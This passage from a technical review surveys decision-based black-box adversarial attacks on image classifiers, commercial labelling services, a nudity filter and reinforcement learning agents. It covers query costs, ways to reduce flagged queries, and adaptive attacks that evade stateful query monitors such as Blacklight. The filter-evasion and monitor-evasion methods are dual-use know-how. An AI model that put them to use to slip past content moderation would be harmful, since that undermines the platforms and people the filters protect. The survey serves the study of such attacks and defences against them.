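Liu and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had neglected the choice of starting direction. Their attack, DPAttack, computes one from the picture without querying the model. The attacker divides the picture into small square blocks and uses the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. They then measure how much the strength of each pattern varies from block to block and generate random noise with the same variation. Finally, they convert this noise back to pixels and keep only the signs, which gives the starting direction. Because pictures vary more in their coarse patterns, neighboring pixels tend to share the same sign.

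RayS and ADBA divide the pixels at fixed places, so a block can contain both signs that should flip and signs that shouldn't, as with pixels 3 and 4 in the example. DPAttack instead treats each run of equal signs in the starting direction as a unit, which reduces about 150,000 values in an ImageNet picture to between 6,000 and 20,000 units. It also stores directions that succeeded alone and compares later directions with them, which makes bad replacements less likely.

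Liu and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.05. The table shows the percentage of 200 ImageNet pictures on which each attack succeeded within a given number of queries. One version of DPAttack uses a fixed block size for the cosine transform, and the other uses about 15 queries to choose a size for each picture.

| Attack | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
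|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack, fixed size | 51.5 | 62.0 | 90.0 | 95.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack, size per picture | 55.0 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 |

DPAttack's advantage is large at 50 and 100 queries and small by 1,000. Differences of a few points mean little, because HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 20.0% with 300 queries to 16.5% with 400. Extra queries can't undo a success, so that drop must come from chance or a difference between runs. The version that chooses a block size for each picture is a fairer comparison with ADBA than the fixed-size version, for which Liu and colleagues used the block size that gave the best average success rate.

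Much of the early gain comes from the starting direction. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.363 along a random Gaussian direction and 0.518 along the RayS starting direction. Many attacks therefore start close to the budget of 0.05, and the fixed-size version succeeded on 37% of pictures within 10 queries.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the new search contributes by replacing it with ADBA's. On the vision transformer ViT-B-32, the replacement lowered the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points at budgets of up to 100 queries, but by 6.5 to 11 points at budgets of 200 to 500. At 500 queries, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of pictures with the old search and the old all-positive start. Changing only the start raised this to 77.0%, changing only the search left it at 75.5%, and changing both raised it to 85.5%. So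 the starting direction matters most early in the attack, and later the attacker needs both changes.

Knowing the victim's weaknesses could give the attacker an even better start, but a wrong guess can make the attack less successful. When Liu and colleagues perturbed only the frequency to which ResNet-50 is most sensitive, success on ResNet-50 rose by 8.5 points at 50 queries. When they attacked ViT in the same way but used a frequency chosen for a different model, success fell by 21 points. They therefore based the starting direction on the picture, which the attacker always has.

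### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues proved five theorems about sign searches, and all of them depend on conditions that may not hold for a real victim.

By the first theorem, enough randomly drawn directions will almost certainly include one that is reasonably well aligned with the gradient. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of pixel values. Even with a favourable choice of the theorem's unspecified constant, a small CIFAR-10 picture needs about 15 trillion draws for a 50% chance of a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient. The theorem shows that good sign directions exist, but it can't explain how RayS finds one in a few hundred queries.

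The second is that RayS approaches the signs of the true gradient. The proof assumes that the boundary is locally flat, that the loss is smooth, and that in each round the attacker picks a block of pixels close to the best available. The last assumption is a large part of what needs proving.

Under the third theorem, DPAttack's starting direction agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, provided that the patterns that vary most in the picture are, on average, those to which the victim is most sensitive. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between variation and sensitivity separately for brightness and for the two colour channels. For brightness, which affects the victims much more than colour does, the correlation was 0.81 on ViT-B-32 and 0.70 on an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. The theorem therefore does little to explain the attack's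 success on ResNet-50, even though the colour correlations there were above 0.9.

According to the last two theorems, searching by runs of equal signs is at least as good per query as dividing the pixels at fixed places, and needs fewer queries when the runs fit the gradient well. Both theorems assume that the gradient's signs form patches and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly. But Liu and colleagues found that among the largest 2% of gradient entries, which matter most to an attack, the patches were only about one pixel long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. They argue that such fragmentation hurts fixed divisions more than their own method. The experiments support their claim that their search is better, but the theorems don't predict how often an attack will succeed within a given number of queries.

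### How far query counts have fallen

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, used 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50 in 2017, and DPAttack averaged 180 on the same architecture in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the progress because DPAttack had a much looser goal. It stops as soon as every change is within 0.05, while the Boundary Attack kept shrinking the perturbation until it would shrink no further.

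Liu and colleagues tested attacks under the same conditions, so their results give a better idea of recent progress. With 5,000 queries available, RayS, ADBA and DPAttack all succeeded on every picture, so their averages include the hard cases. RayS averaged 522 queries (median 263), ADBA 249 (median 102), and DPAttack 180 (median 39). From RayS in 2020 to DPAttack in 2026, the average fell to about a third and the median to about a seventh.

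ResNet-50 is also easy to attack by current standards. Liu and colleagues tested attacks on a large CLIP model, which classifies pictures by matching them to text, using ObjectNet photographs and the same budget of 0.05. DPAttack succeeded on 50.0% of pictures within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, compared with 20.5% and 61.0% for ADBA. DPAttack succeeded on all of them only when allowed 40,000 queries.

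### Why targeted attacks are harder

Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one chosen label, whereas an untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can produce any of 999 wrong ones. In tests by Brendel and colleagues on VGG-19, the median squared perturbation was ten times larger for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and 34 times larger with the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack's increase is nearly sixfold when measured in unsquared length.

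Sign searches can also fail because a straight line in a sign direction may never enter the target label's region. The Boundary Attack avoids this by starting from a picture with the target label. A sign search can't do quite the same, since moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount rarely turns one picture into another. The attacker can only record whether each pixel value in the target picture is higher or lower than in the original, and use those signs as a direction.

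In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often such a direction reaches the target. They took 5,000 pictures from each dataset, gave each a random target label, and followed the direction through 200 radii from 0 to 1. They did the same with directions from pictures that did not have the target label.

| Dataset | Unrelated picture | Picture of the target class |
|---|---|---|
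| CIFAR-10 | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 10.1% |

On ImageNet, using a picture of the target class improved the chance of reaching the target about twentyfold, but nine in ten directions still missed. A real attacker would do worse than these numbers suggest, because a radius of 1 allows every pixel value to be turned fully on or off, while a practical attack has to reach the target within a much smaller radius.

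Yuan and colleagues also report that a single query along the same kind of direction reached the target for 47.2% of ImageNet pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1%, because checking 200 points should succeed at least about as often as checking one. The 10.1% figure fits their other results better, since their full attack found a usable direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet pictures within 10,000 queries.

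GuidedRay tries many directions to improve the chance of finding one that makes the victim give the target label. To create each direction, the attacker adds noise to the target picture, rotates it, crops it or changes its colours, then takes the signs of the difference between the result and the picture being attacked. The attacker tests each direction with one query at a single radius. When the victim gives the target label, the attacker switches to the RayS search to reduce the radius.

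Variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together. In a CIFAR-10 test, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions that were very alike or very different. Individual directions reached the target about equally often, 38.1% and 40.3% of the time. But 98% of the varied sets contained at least one direction that worked, compared with 73% of the similar sets. Giving RayS the direction from one target picture, without variations, improved it only modestly.

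Even with this method, targeted attacks on ImageNet remain difficult. Yuan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.2 per pixel value, four times the limit in the DPAttack tests. Against the network DenseNet-121, GuidedRay succeeded on 24.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 40.2% within 5,000. HopSkipJump reached 18.3% and 35.5%, and RayS never succeeded. In untargeted attacks on the same network with a limit of only 0.03, both GuidedRay and RayS succeeded on 67.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries. Giving GuidedRay 30 pictures of the target class instead of one raised its targeted success rate after 5,000 queries to 77.4%.

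### Attacks on models trained to resist them

Gradient masking does little to stop decision-based attacks either, since they never use the victim's gradient. In defensive distillation, developers train a second network on a first network's softened confidence scores, which leaves the second with gradients close to zero. Brendel and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method failed completely against two such networks. The Boundary Attack still worked, though its perturbations were about 8% longer than on undefended networks for handwritten digits and 50% longer for CIFAR-10.

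RayS can expose similar weaknesses in defences that appear strong. Chen and Gu ran it on several models whose developers had claimed high accuracy under attack. On some of them, accuracy was up to 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps.

Adversarial training is a much better defense. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, Liu and colleagues found that the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% and 48.5% of pictures within 1,000 queries, roughly half their success rate on ResNet-50. ADBA reached 45.0%, RayS 44.5%, and HopSkipJump 10.5%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, RayS, ADBA and both versions of DPAttack all scored between 20.0% and 22.5%. With 200 pictures per test, gaps this small are weak evidence that one attack is better.

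The new starting direction also helps less against these models. On the adversarially trained ImageNet network, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of pictures within 500 queries when it began from the old direction, but only 37.0% when it began from DPAttack's. DPAttack's own search raised the success rate to 50.5%. A starting direction that works well on ordinary models therefore may not help against a defended one.

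Targeted attacks almost always fail against adversarially trained networks. When Yuan and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of pictures within 5,000 queries, compared with 81.0% on an undefended network of the same design. It also succeeded on 5.7% against TRADES, a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances resistance to attack against ordinary accuracy. No other attack they tried exceeded 1.3% on either defended network.

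## How reliable are these attacks against deployed models?

Researchers who attack a network on their own computers can send it millions of queries at almost no cost. A commercial service charges for queries, accepts only ordinary image files and can close an attacker's account. Tests on such services are fewer and smaller than tests on downloaded networks, and their results vary widely.

### Early tests on commercial services

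Brendel and colleagues called the Boundary Attack "reliable" in their paper's title and tested it on two deployed models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. One model recognised more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. The researchers selected photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai identified each one correctly. The attack used only the name of the top match, although Clarifai also returned confidence scores. It counted as successful if the model named a different brand or person, or none.

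Brendel and colleagues published five examples for each Clarifai model but no success rate. They found these models harder to attack than ImageNet networks such as VGG-19. For a few pictures, including the Shell and SAP logos, the average squared change per pixel value was about 10⁻⁷, as on ImageNet. For most, it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical change was 0.03 to 0.1, which is 100 to 300 times larger than on the ImageNet networks. Some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise, although the researchers judged most nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

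The Clarifai examples are thin evidence that the Boundary Attack is reliable. The attack always ends with an image that the model mislabels, so its success depends on how close that image is to the original. The examples show that it can get close on a commercial model the attacker knows nothing about, but not how often, because the researchers chose the pictures. The paper has better evidence for a narrower claim, that masking a network's gradients doesn't stop the attack.

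In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for only its top few labels. They started with a picture of a dog and gradually turned it into a photograph of skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The attack was targeted, which made it harder than the Clarifai test, but it also showed only that such an attack could work and didn't measure how often it would.

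*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the few decision-based attacks researchers had tried on commercial systems used only three to five samples. Fees are one reason these tests were so small. As attacks came to need fewer queries, larger tests became affordable.

### Four image-labelling services in 2026

Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack, which starts from a direction computed from the picture itself, on four commercial services: Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent DetectLabel Pro and Baidu General Image Recognition. They used random ImageNet pictures and, because of the fees, compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the strongest older attack in their earlier tests. The table gives the untargeted success rate, then the average number of queries per successful attack.

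| Attack | Largest change | Imagga | Google | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | 0.05 | 83%, 105 | 53%, 28 | 33%, 26 | 65%, 26 |
| DPAttack, fixed size | 0.05 | 90%, 38 | 91%, 23 | 67%, 15 | 88%, 13 |
| DPAttack, size per picture | 0.05 | 100%, 20 | 100%, 19 | 75%, 20 | 90%, 20 |
| ADBA | 0.1 | 99%, 70 | 68%, 26 | 56%, 35 | 80%, 27 |
| DPAttack, fixed size | 0.1 | 100%, 8 | 94%, 14 | 100%, 14 | 98%, 14 |
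| DPAttack, size per picture | 0.1 | 100%, 16 | 100%, 16 | 97%, 16 | 99%, 16 |

The gap between the two attacks is so large that chance is unlikely to explain most of it. Liu and colleagues normally used 200 pictures per test, which gives success rates in steps of half a percentage point. All 24 rates in the commercial tests are whole numbers, so they either used a smaller sample, perhaps 100 pictures, or rounded the results. With 100 pictures, a measured rate of 75% has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

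The query averages leave out failed attacks, so they are a poor measure of how many queries ADBA needs. On ResNet-50, ADBA averaged 32 queries with a limit of 50, but 249 with a limit of 5,000. Its averages of 26 to 35 on Google, Tencent and Baidu seem to result from a similarly low limit. With more queries, ADBA would probably have succeeded on many more pictures there.

Surprisingly, the commercial services were easier to attack than laboratory networks. On Google Cloud Vision, the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each picture succeeded every time with an average of 19 queries. On ResNet-50, it needed 180 to do the same with the same perturbation budget. The newer networks ConvNeXt, Swin and DeiT were even harder to attack, and it succeeded on only 18.5% of pictures within 50 queries. Google's model seems unlikely to be less robust than all of these, so much of the difference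 may come from how successes were counted.

### What counts as success when a service returns many labels?

An ImageNet classifier must choose one of 1,000 labels, but a labelling service has its own vocabulary and may return a list of labels for one photograph, such as "dog", "mammal", "snout" and "grass". Several of these are correct, and their scores may be close together.

The easiest test of success is whether the top label changes. An attack passes it if "mammal" overtakes "dog", even though "dog" is still on the list. A stricter test requires "dog" to disappear from the list, and an even stricter one requires every dog-related label to disappear. Brendel and colleagues used only the top label in their Clarifai test, but they also describe a stricter test that requires the correct label to be missing from the model's top k answers.

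The right test depends on what the attacker wants. If an online shop files each product under its top label, changing that label is enough to misplace a product. If a filter blocks a picture when any of its labels is forbidden, the attacker has to remove every forbidden label, so a success rate based on the top label overstates the danger. The 100% success rate against Google would be much less surprising if swaps between related labels counted as successes.

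### How visible is a change of 0.1?

On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and 14 times the change in the panda example. DPAttack and ADBA also change nearly every pixel value by the full amount allowed. Brendel and colleagues measured the Clarifai perturbations by their average squared change and found values up to 10⁻². A change of 0.1 equals that maximum, and a change of 0.05 gives 2.5 × 10⁻³.

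Debenedetti and colleagues describe perturbations of 32/255, or about 0.125, as noticeable, though the content of the pictures remained clear. A change of 0.1 is a fifth smaller, so it is probably visible too, especially in smooth areas such as sky or skin. Liu and colleagues report that their perturbations look much like those of RayS and ADBA, and slightly worse than those of other kinds of attack.

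This hardly matters to some attackers. Someone who posts a forbidden picture needs other people to recognise what it shows, which they can do despite a lot of noise. An attacker who wants to alter a picture without anyone suspecting it would have to make much smaller changes, and the 0.1 results are little evidence of how often that would work.

### From image files to cameras

The commercial tests all used image files, so the attacker could set every pixel value exactly. Brendel and colleagues motivated their work partly with self-driving cars and altered street signs, but an attacker who changes a real sign lacks this control because the pixel values that reach the car's classifier also depend on distance, viewing angle, light and the camera. The perturbation would have to work across all of these conditions, while a query attack on a file finds one that works for a single exact input.

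Physical systems often need to locate objects as well as label them. Liu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, a freely available object detector, using only the boxes it drew. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's average precision on the picture fell below 0.2. Average precision scores how well the boxes match the real objects, from 0 to 1. With up to 50 queries, the versions of DPAttack succeeded on 35.5% to 43.5% of pictures and ADBA on 17%. With up to 1,000, the rates rose to between 65% and 70.5% for DPAttack and 39.5% for ADBA. So decision-based attacks do work on detectors, but the researchers were still sending image files to a model on their own machines.

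An attacker may have physical access to a device and still be unable to inspect the model it runs. Debenedetti and colleagues give a phone's authentication system as an example. The attacker pays no fee for each query, but a phone that demands a passcode after a few failed face scans allows fewer queries than even the fastest of these attacks needs on average.

### Some queries cost more than others

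An attacker who tests a social media site's filter has to upload the content it is meant to catch, whereas labelling services sell answers to anyone and have no reason to care what a picture shows. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers are wrong to give every query the same weight when counting them. They call a query flagged if the attacked model puts it in a forbidden class. This depends only on the model's answer, so a wrongly blocked picture of a puppy is flagged, and a successful adversarial example isn't.

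If c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one, an attack costs

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries and Q_flagged the number of flagged ones.

Debenedetti and colleagues first counted the flagged queries in existing attacks on ResNet-50, treating each image's original label as the forbidden class. They ran the attacks in the table until the median perturbation shrank to an L2 norm of 10 or an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

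| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| L2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| L2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| L2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| L-infinity | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| L-infinity | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

Shares near one half are expected because about half of random moves from a nearly flat boundary lead to the forbidden side, and a binary search also lands on each side about equally often.

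### How to spend fewer flagged queries

Random directions are hard to improve on, because knowing which ones would be flagged would mean already knowing what the queries are meant to find out. Searches along a line are easier to improve. Debenedetti and colleagues compare them to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, where a broken egg represents a flagged query. With plenty of eggs, a binary search needs the fewest drops, but someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up floor by floor.

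Suppose the boundary is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 positions on a line. A binary search takes about 10 queries, 5 of them flagged on average. An attacker who starts on the permitted side and moves one position at a time needs about 500 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move in steps of about 32 positions until a query is flagged, then search the last interval one position at a time. This takes about 32 queries, two of them flagged. The best choice depends on how much weight the attacker gives a flag. In the next table, an ordinary query has a weight of 1.

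| Search | Cost if a flag adds 10 | If it adds 100 | If it adds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60 | 510 | 5,010 |
| Two stages | 52 | 232 | 2,032 |
| One position at a time | 510 | 600 | 1,500 |

Debenedetti and colleagues built these searches into four attacks and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. RayS gained the most in practice. On ImageNet, its flagged queries fell from 244 to 103, while its total queries rose only from 328 to about 390. A version of RayS with a two-stage search made fewer flagged queries and fewer total queries than the original, partly because it stopped measuring a new direction once that direction was clearly better than the old one.

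The L2 attacks had to make far more unflagged queries to reduce their flagged ones. The 7.3-fold reduction was for OPT, the least efficient attack in the comparison. Its improved version needed 686 flagged queries, only 1.4 times fewer than ordinary HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump's own improved version cut flagged queries by a factor of about 1.6 but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. By the cost formula, this lowers the total cost only if a flag costs at least 3,300 times as much as an ordinary query.

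Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. This range includes the break-even point, so we can't tell from it whether the improved HopSkipJump is worth using. They conclude that L2 attacks may not be cost-effective against real security systems.

They also proved that OPT's way of estimating gradients, combined with the one-position-at-a-time search, needs fewer flagged queries than Sign-OPT's by a factor of d², where d is the number of pixel values. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, d² is more than 20 billion, but the factor in the experiments was about 2.2. The proof compares upper bounds that hold for long runs and leaves out constants, so it gives a reason to expect some saving but doesn't show how large it would be.

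A transfer attack that uses no queries can't be flagged before the final attempt, but it succeeds less often. An attacker who trains a substitute model on the victim's answers loses part of that advantage, because they have to submit forbidden examples to learn how the victim labels them. Score-based attacks usually start from the forbidden picture and move towards the decision boundary, so every query before the first success is flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that security systems would reveal their scores.

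### A test on a commercial content filter

Debenedetti and colleagues then attacked a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. It rates pictures from 1 (highly unlikely to contain such material) to 5 (highly likely), and they counted a rating of 4 or 5 as a flag. To avoid collecting new explicit material, they used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently marked as unsuitable.

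The detector was much harder to fool than the laboratory models. The researchers suggest that rounding was the reason, because many decision-based attacks rely on adjustments much finer than the 1/255 steps of an ordinary image file. With rounding, RayS can't detect that a new direction is better if the improvement is smaller than one step.

The table shows how many queries each version of RayS needed before the median perturbation fell to 32/255.

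| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts at seven flags each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| RayS with fewer flags | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The account numbers are hypothetical, because the detector's owner sells it as a service and doesn't punish customers for submitting explicit pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues took the figure of seven from Meta's rules, under which a seventh violation brings a one-day ban on posting. An attacker could wait out the ban and continue with the same account, at the risk of longer bans, so the attack might take fewer accounts and more time.

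However, a median of 32/255 means that about half of the pictures needed a larger change, so at that perturbation budget the attack succeeded only about 50% of the time, with 79 flags per picture. An attacker would lose a dozen accounts for an even chance of posting one visibly noisy picture, so the attack works but is hardly reliable.

DPAttack's results on labelling services look far more alarming, with near-certain success in about 20 queries. This is partly because DPAttack is newer and starts in a better direction. Labelling services are also easier to fool, since several other labels may already score almost as high as the top one. The content filter has only one permitted outcome, so evading it is more like a targeted attack.

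### Putting a price on both kinds of query

A method that counts only flagged queries ignores how many others an attack makes. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) show how misleading this can be with an example based on X, formerly Twitter. The site allows 2,400 posts a day, and they assume it suspends an account after about ten violations. They estimate that the version of HopSkipJump with fewer flags makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones.

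The attacker would lose 10 accounts to the 100 flags. If the attacker also opens a new account each time the daily limit is reached, a million posts require about 400 more, so nearly all of the accounts go to the queries that were supposed to use few resources.

The conclusion holds even if the figure of a million is too high. Debenedetti and colleagues' counts for ResNet-50 imply closer to 200,000 unflagged queries per 100 flags, which would still take about 80 accounts. But the conclusion assumes the attacker is in a hurry. With 10 accounts, an attacker could make a million posts in six weeks. An attacker can partly substitute time for accounts, and a single cost ratio can't represent both.

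Salmani and colleagues set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and that of a flagged query to c*, and adapted both main parts of a decision-based attack to this ratio. In the line search, the attacker tests a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the permitted end of the interval instead of the middle. If c* is 9, the first test is a tenth of the way along, with a one-in-ten chance of being flagged and an expected cost of 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8, compared with 5 for a test in the middle. However, the attacker learns less from each query, so the search takes more of them.

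With c* = 1, this is an ordinary binary search, and as c* grows without limit, it becomes the search that moves one position at a time. Salmani and colleagues proved that, if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the expected cost grows no faster than c* · log(1/τ) / log(c* + 1), where τ is the required precision, compared with c* · log(1/τ) for a binary search. In a trial with c* = 1,000, the binary search cost about 2.5 times as much.

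The second change is to the random directions used to estimate the gradient. Debenedetti and colleagues had replaced HopSkipJump's estimate with OPT's, which accounts for much of the large increase in unflagged queries. Salmani and colleagues kept HopSkipJump's method but drew the random points around a centre slightly inside the permitted region. Fewer of these points are flagged, and the attacker gives the flagged ones more weight because they are rarer.

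The reported total costs are up to 40% lower than those of earlier attacks in some settings, with an advantage even when unflagged queries are free. The experiments used image classifiers such as ResNet, vision transformers and CLIP. A 40% saving would reduce 12 lost accounts to about 7, which helps an attacker but doesn't make the attack cheap.

### Monitoring the history of queries

A service can also look for query attacks by comparing the images it receives. Ordinary users mostly submit unrelated images, while a query attack sends many slightly different versions of one image. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed a detector that looks for this pattern by remembering earlier queries instead of judging each one alone. Blacklight, by Huiying Li and colleagues (2022), computes a set of short fingerprints for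 every incoming image and flags the image when too many of them match those of an earlier one.

Blacklight works very well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Liu and colleagues ran eight attacks on the vision transformer ViT-B-32 with a limit of 100 queries per image and counted an attack as failed once Blacklight detected it.

| Attack | Success rate | Detected | Average query at first detection |
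|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| RayS | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| ADBA | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| DPAttack, fixed size | 22% | 78% | 15.7 |
| DPAttack, size per picture | 24.5% | 76.5% | 20.3 |
| DPAttack, fixed size, adapted to Blacklight | 41% | 0% | none |
| DPAttack, size per picture, adapted to Blacklight | 43% | 0% | none |

The unadapted versions of DPAttack succeeded on almost a quarter of the pictures because they finished before they were detected. A defence that takes 16 to 20 queries to detect an attack is too slow to stop one that needs only 10, so making attacks more query-efficient also weakens this kind of defence.

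The reported 0% detection rate applies only to the adapted versions, which Liu and colleagues designed with knowledge of how Blacklight works. Those versions still failed on more than half of the pictures, mostly because they ran out of queries. Without any monitor, DPAttack succeeded on 44.5% to 48% of pictures against the same network with the same query limit. Blacklight therefore lowered the adapted attacker's success rate by only a few percentage points.

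In another test, on ResNet-18, the version that chooses a block size for each picture succeeded every time without detection, using 16 queries on average. An earlier attack designed to succeed with a guaranteed probability did equally well but needed 603. The perturbations were large, with an L2 norm of more than 30, or about 0.08 per value if spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacks would succeed less often if a defender could force the changes to be much smaller.

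Attacks other than DPAttack can also get past defences of this kind. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), Feng, Hooda and colleagues adapted several existing attacks and raised their success rate against such defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on multiple datasets. A high detection rate against standard attacks is therefore poor evidence of how a monitor will perform once attackers know about it. A monitor's value also depends on how often it wrongly flags ordinary users, some of whom upload many similar photographs of the same scene.

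Monitoring could still make attacks harder when a service combines it with penalties for forbidden content. The methods that reduce flagged queries send more unflagged ones, all slight variations on one picture, which is the pattern a history monitor is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include such monitors in their definition of stealth, so the reductions they report may not hold on a service that uses both defences.

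## How well do black-box perturbations work on reinforcement learning agents?

A reinforcement learning agent gets a new observation at every step, so an attacker has little time to perturb each one, whereas a photograph stays the same between queries and leaves the attacker plenty of time. Causing the agent to take a single wrong action also may not do any damage.

### What changes when the victim keeps acting

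In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) say that agents are harder to attack than classifiers partly because they can correct their mistakes. For example, an agent playing the video game Pong that moves its paddle the wrong way while the ball is far away can usually move it back in time. The paper's attacks varied widely in effect from run to run. The researchers attribute this to the starting point, since an agent far from danger is harder to defeat.

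An agent learns mostly from situations that its own play produces, so one wrong action can also lead it into an unfamiliar situation, where it may keep making mistakes after the perturbation has stopped.

Many image attacks test hundreds of versions of the same input. To measure how much reward an agent loses with each version, the attacker would have to return the environment to the same state every time. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argue that this rules out such attacks on agents in a changing environment. The problem is smaller for an attacker who can feed made-up observations to their own copy of the victim, perhaps bought as a product. This attacker doesn't need to rewind the environment to find out which action the victim would choose, but can't find out how much reward the victim would lose by taking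 it.

The agent's memory is another obstacle. Agents that play Atari games usually act on the last four frames together to tell how things are moving, and three of those frames are already in memory when the newest one arrives. Tekgul and Marchal point out that some published attacks perturb all four at once. To do this, an attacker would need to rewrite the agent's memory, and an attacker with that ability wouldn't need adversarial examples.

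### How many queries fit into one step?

In a 1,000-step episode, an attack that makes 20 queries per step makes 20,000 queries in total, and one that makes 1,000 per step makes a million.

Time is often the tighter limit. A controller that runs at 20 Hz chooses an action every 50 ms. If one forward pass through its network takes 5 ms, ten passes fit into a step. The agent uses one to choose its action, which leaves nine for the attacker. Twenty queries take 100 ms, or two steps, and a thousand take 5 seconds, or 100 steps.

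Nine queries can be enough if the observation is small. In CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the observation is four numbers, so an attacker who can see scores could measure the whole gradient by finite differences in eight queries, or 40 ms. The same measurement on an Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels would take 14,112 queries, or 71 seconds.

An attacker with several copies of the victim can send queries in parallel. This speeds up gradient estimation, because the attacker can choose all the queries in advance, but it helps less with a binary search, where each query depends on the previous answer. Most attackers instead do the slow work before the episode starts, by preparing a substitute agent or a perturbation that works on many frames.

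### Perturbations transferred from another agent

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* tested whether fast gradient sign perturbations computed on one agent transfer to another agent trained on the same Atari game. The two agents differed only in their random starting weights in the easier setting, and also in their learning algorithms in the harder one. The attack became weaker as the attacker knew less, but transfer between algorithms still cut the victim's return significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets.

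Perturbations that changed a few pixels by a lot transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they worked nearly as well when transferred across algorithms as they did with full access to the victim. In one Pong frame, the best such perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Any good Pong player has to follow the ball, so it makes sense that a fake ball would fool agents with different networks.

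*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun) gives exact returns for three games. The substitute agents had a different network architecture from the victim. Each return in the table is an average over ten trials.

| Game and return without an attack | Attack | Return with access to the victim's gradients | Return under transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 345.8 | Fast gradient sign, 0.0005 | 18.9 | 116.6 |
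| Breakout, 345.8 | Carlini and Wagner | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| Pong, 20.6 | Fast gradient sign, 0.003 | −21.0 | 19.5 |
| Pong, 20.6 | Carlini and Wagner | −19.5 | 20.5 |
| Chopper Command, 3,260 | Fast gradient sign, 0.01 | 440 | 1,980 |
| Chopper Command, 3,260 | Carlini and Wagner | 250 | 1,890 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the return ranges from −21 to 21. An attacker with the victim's gradients made the agent lose every point, while transferred perturbations lowered its return by about one point at most. In Breakout, transferred perturbations reduced the agent's score by between two thirds and seven eighths. The attacker can't know beforehand whether the effect will be small or large.

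The Breakout perturbation of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. An attacker could not show a change that small on the screen, so they would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software after it had converted the frame.

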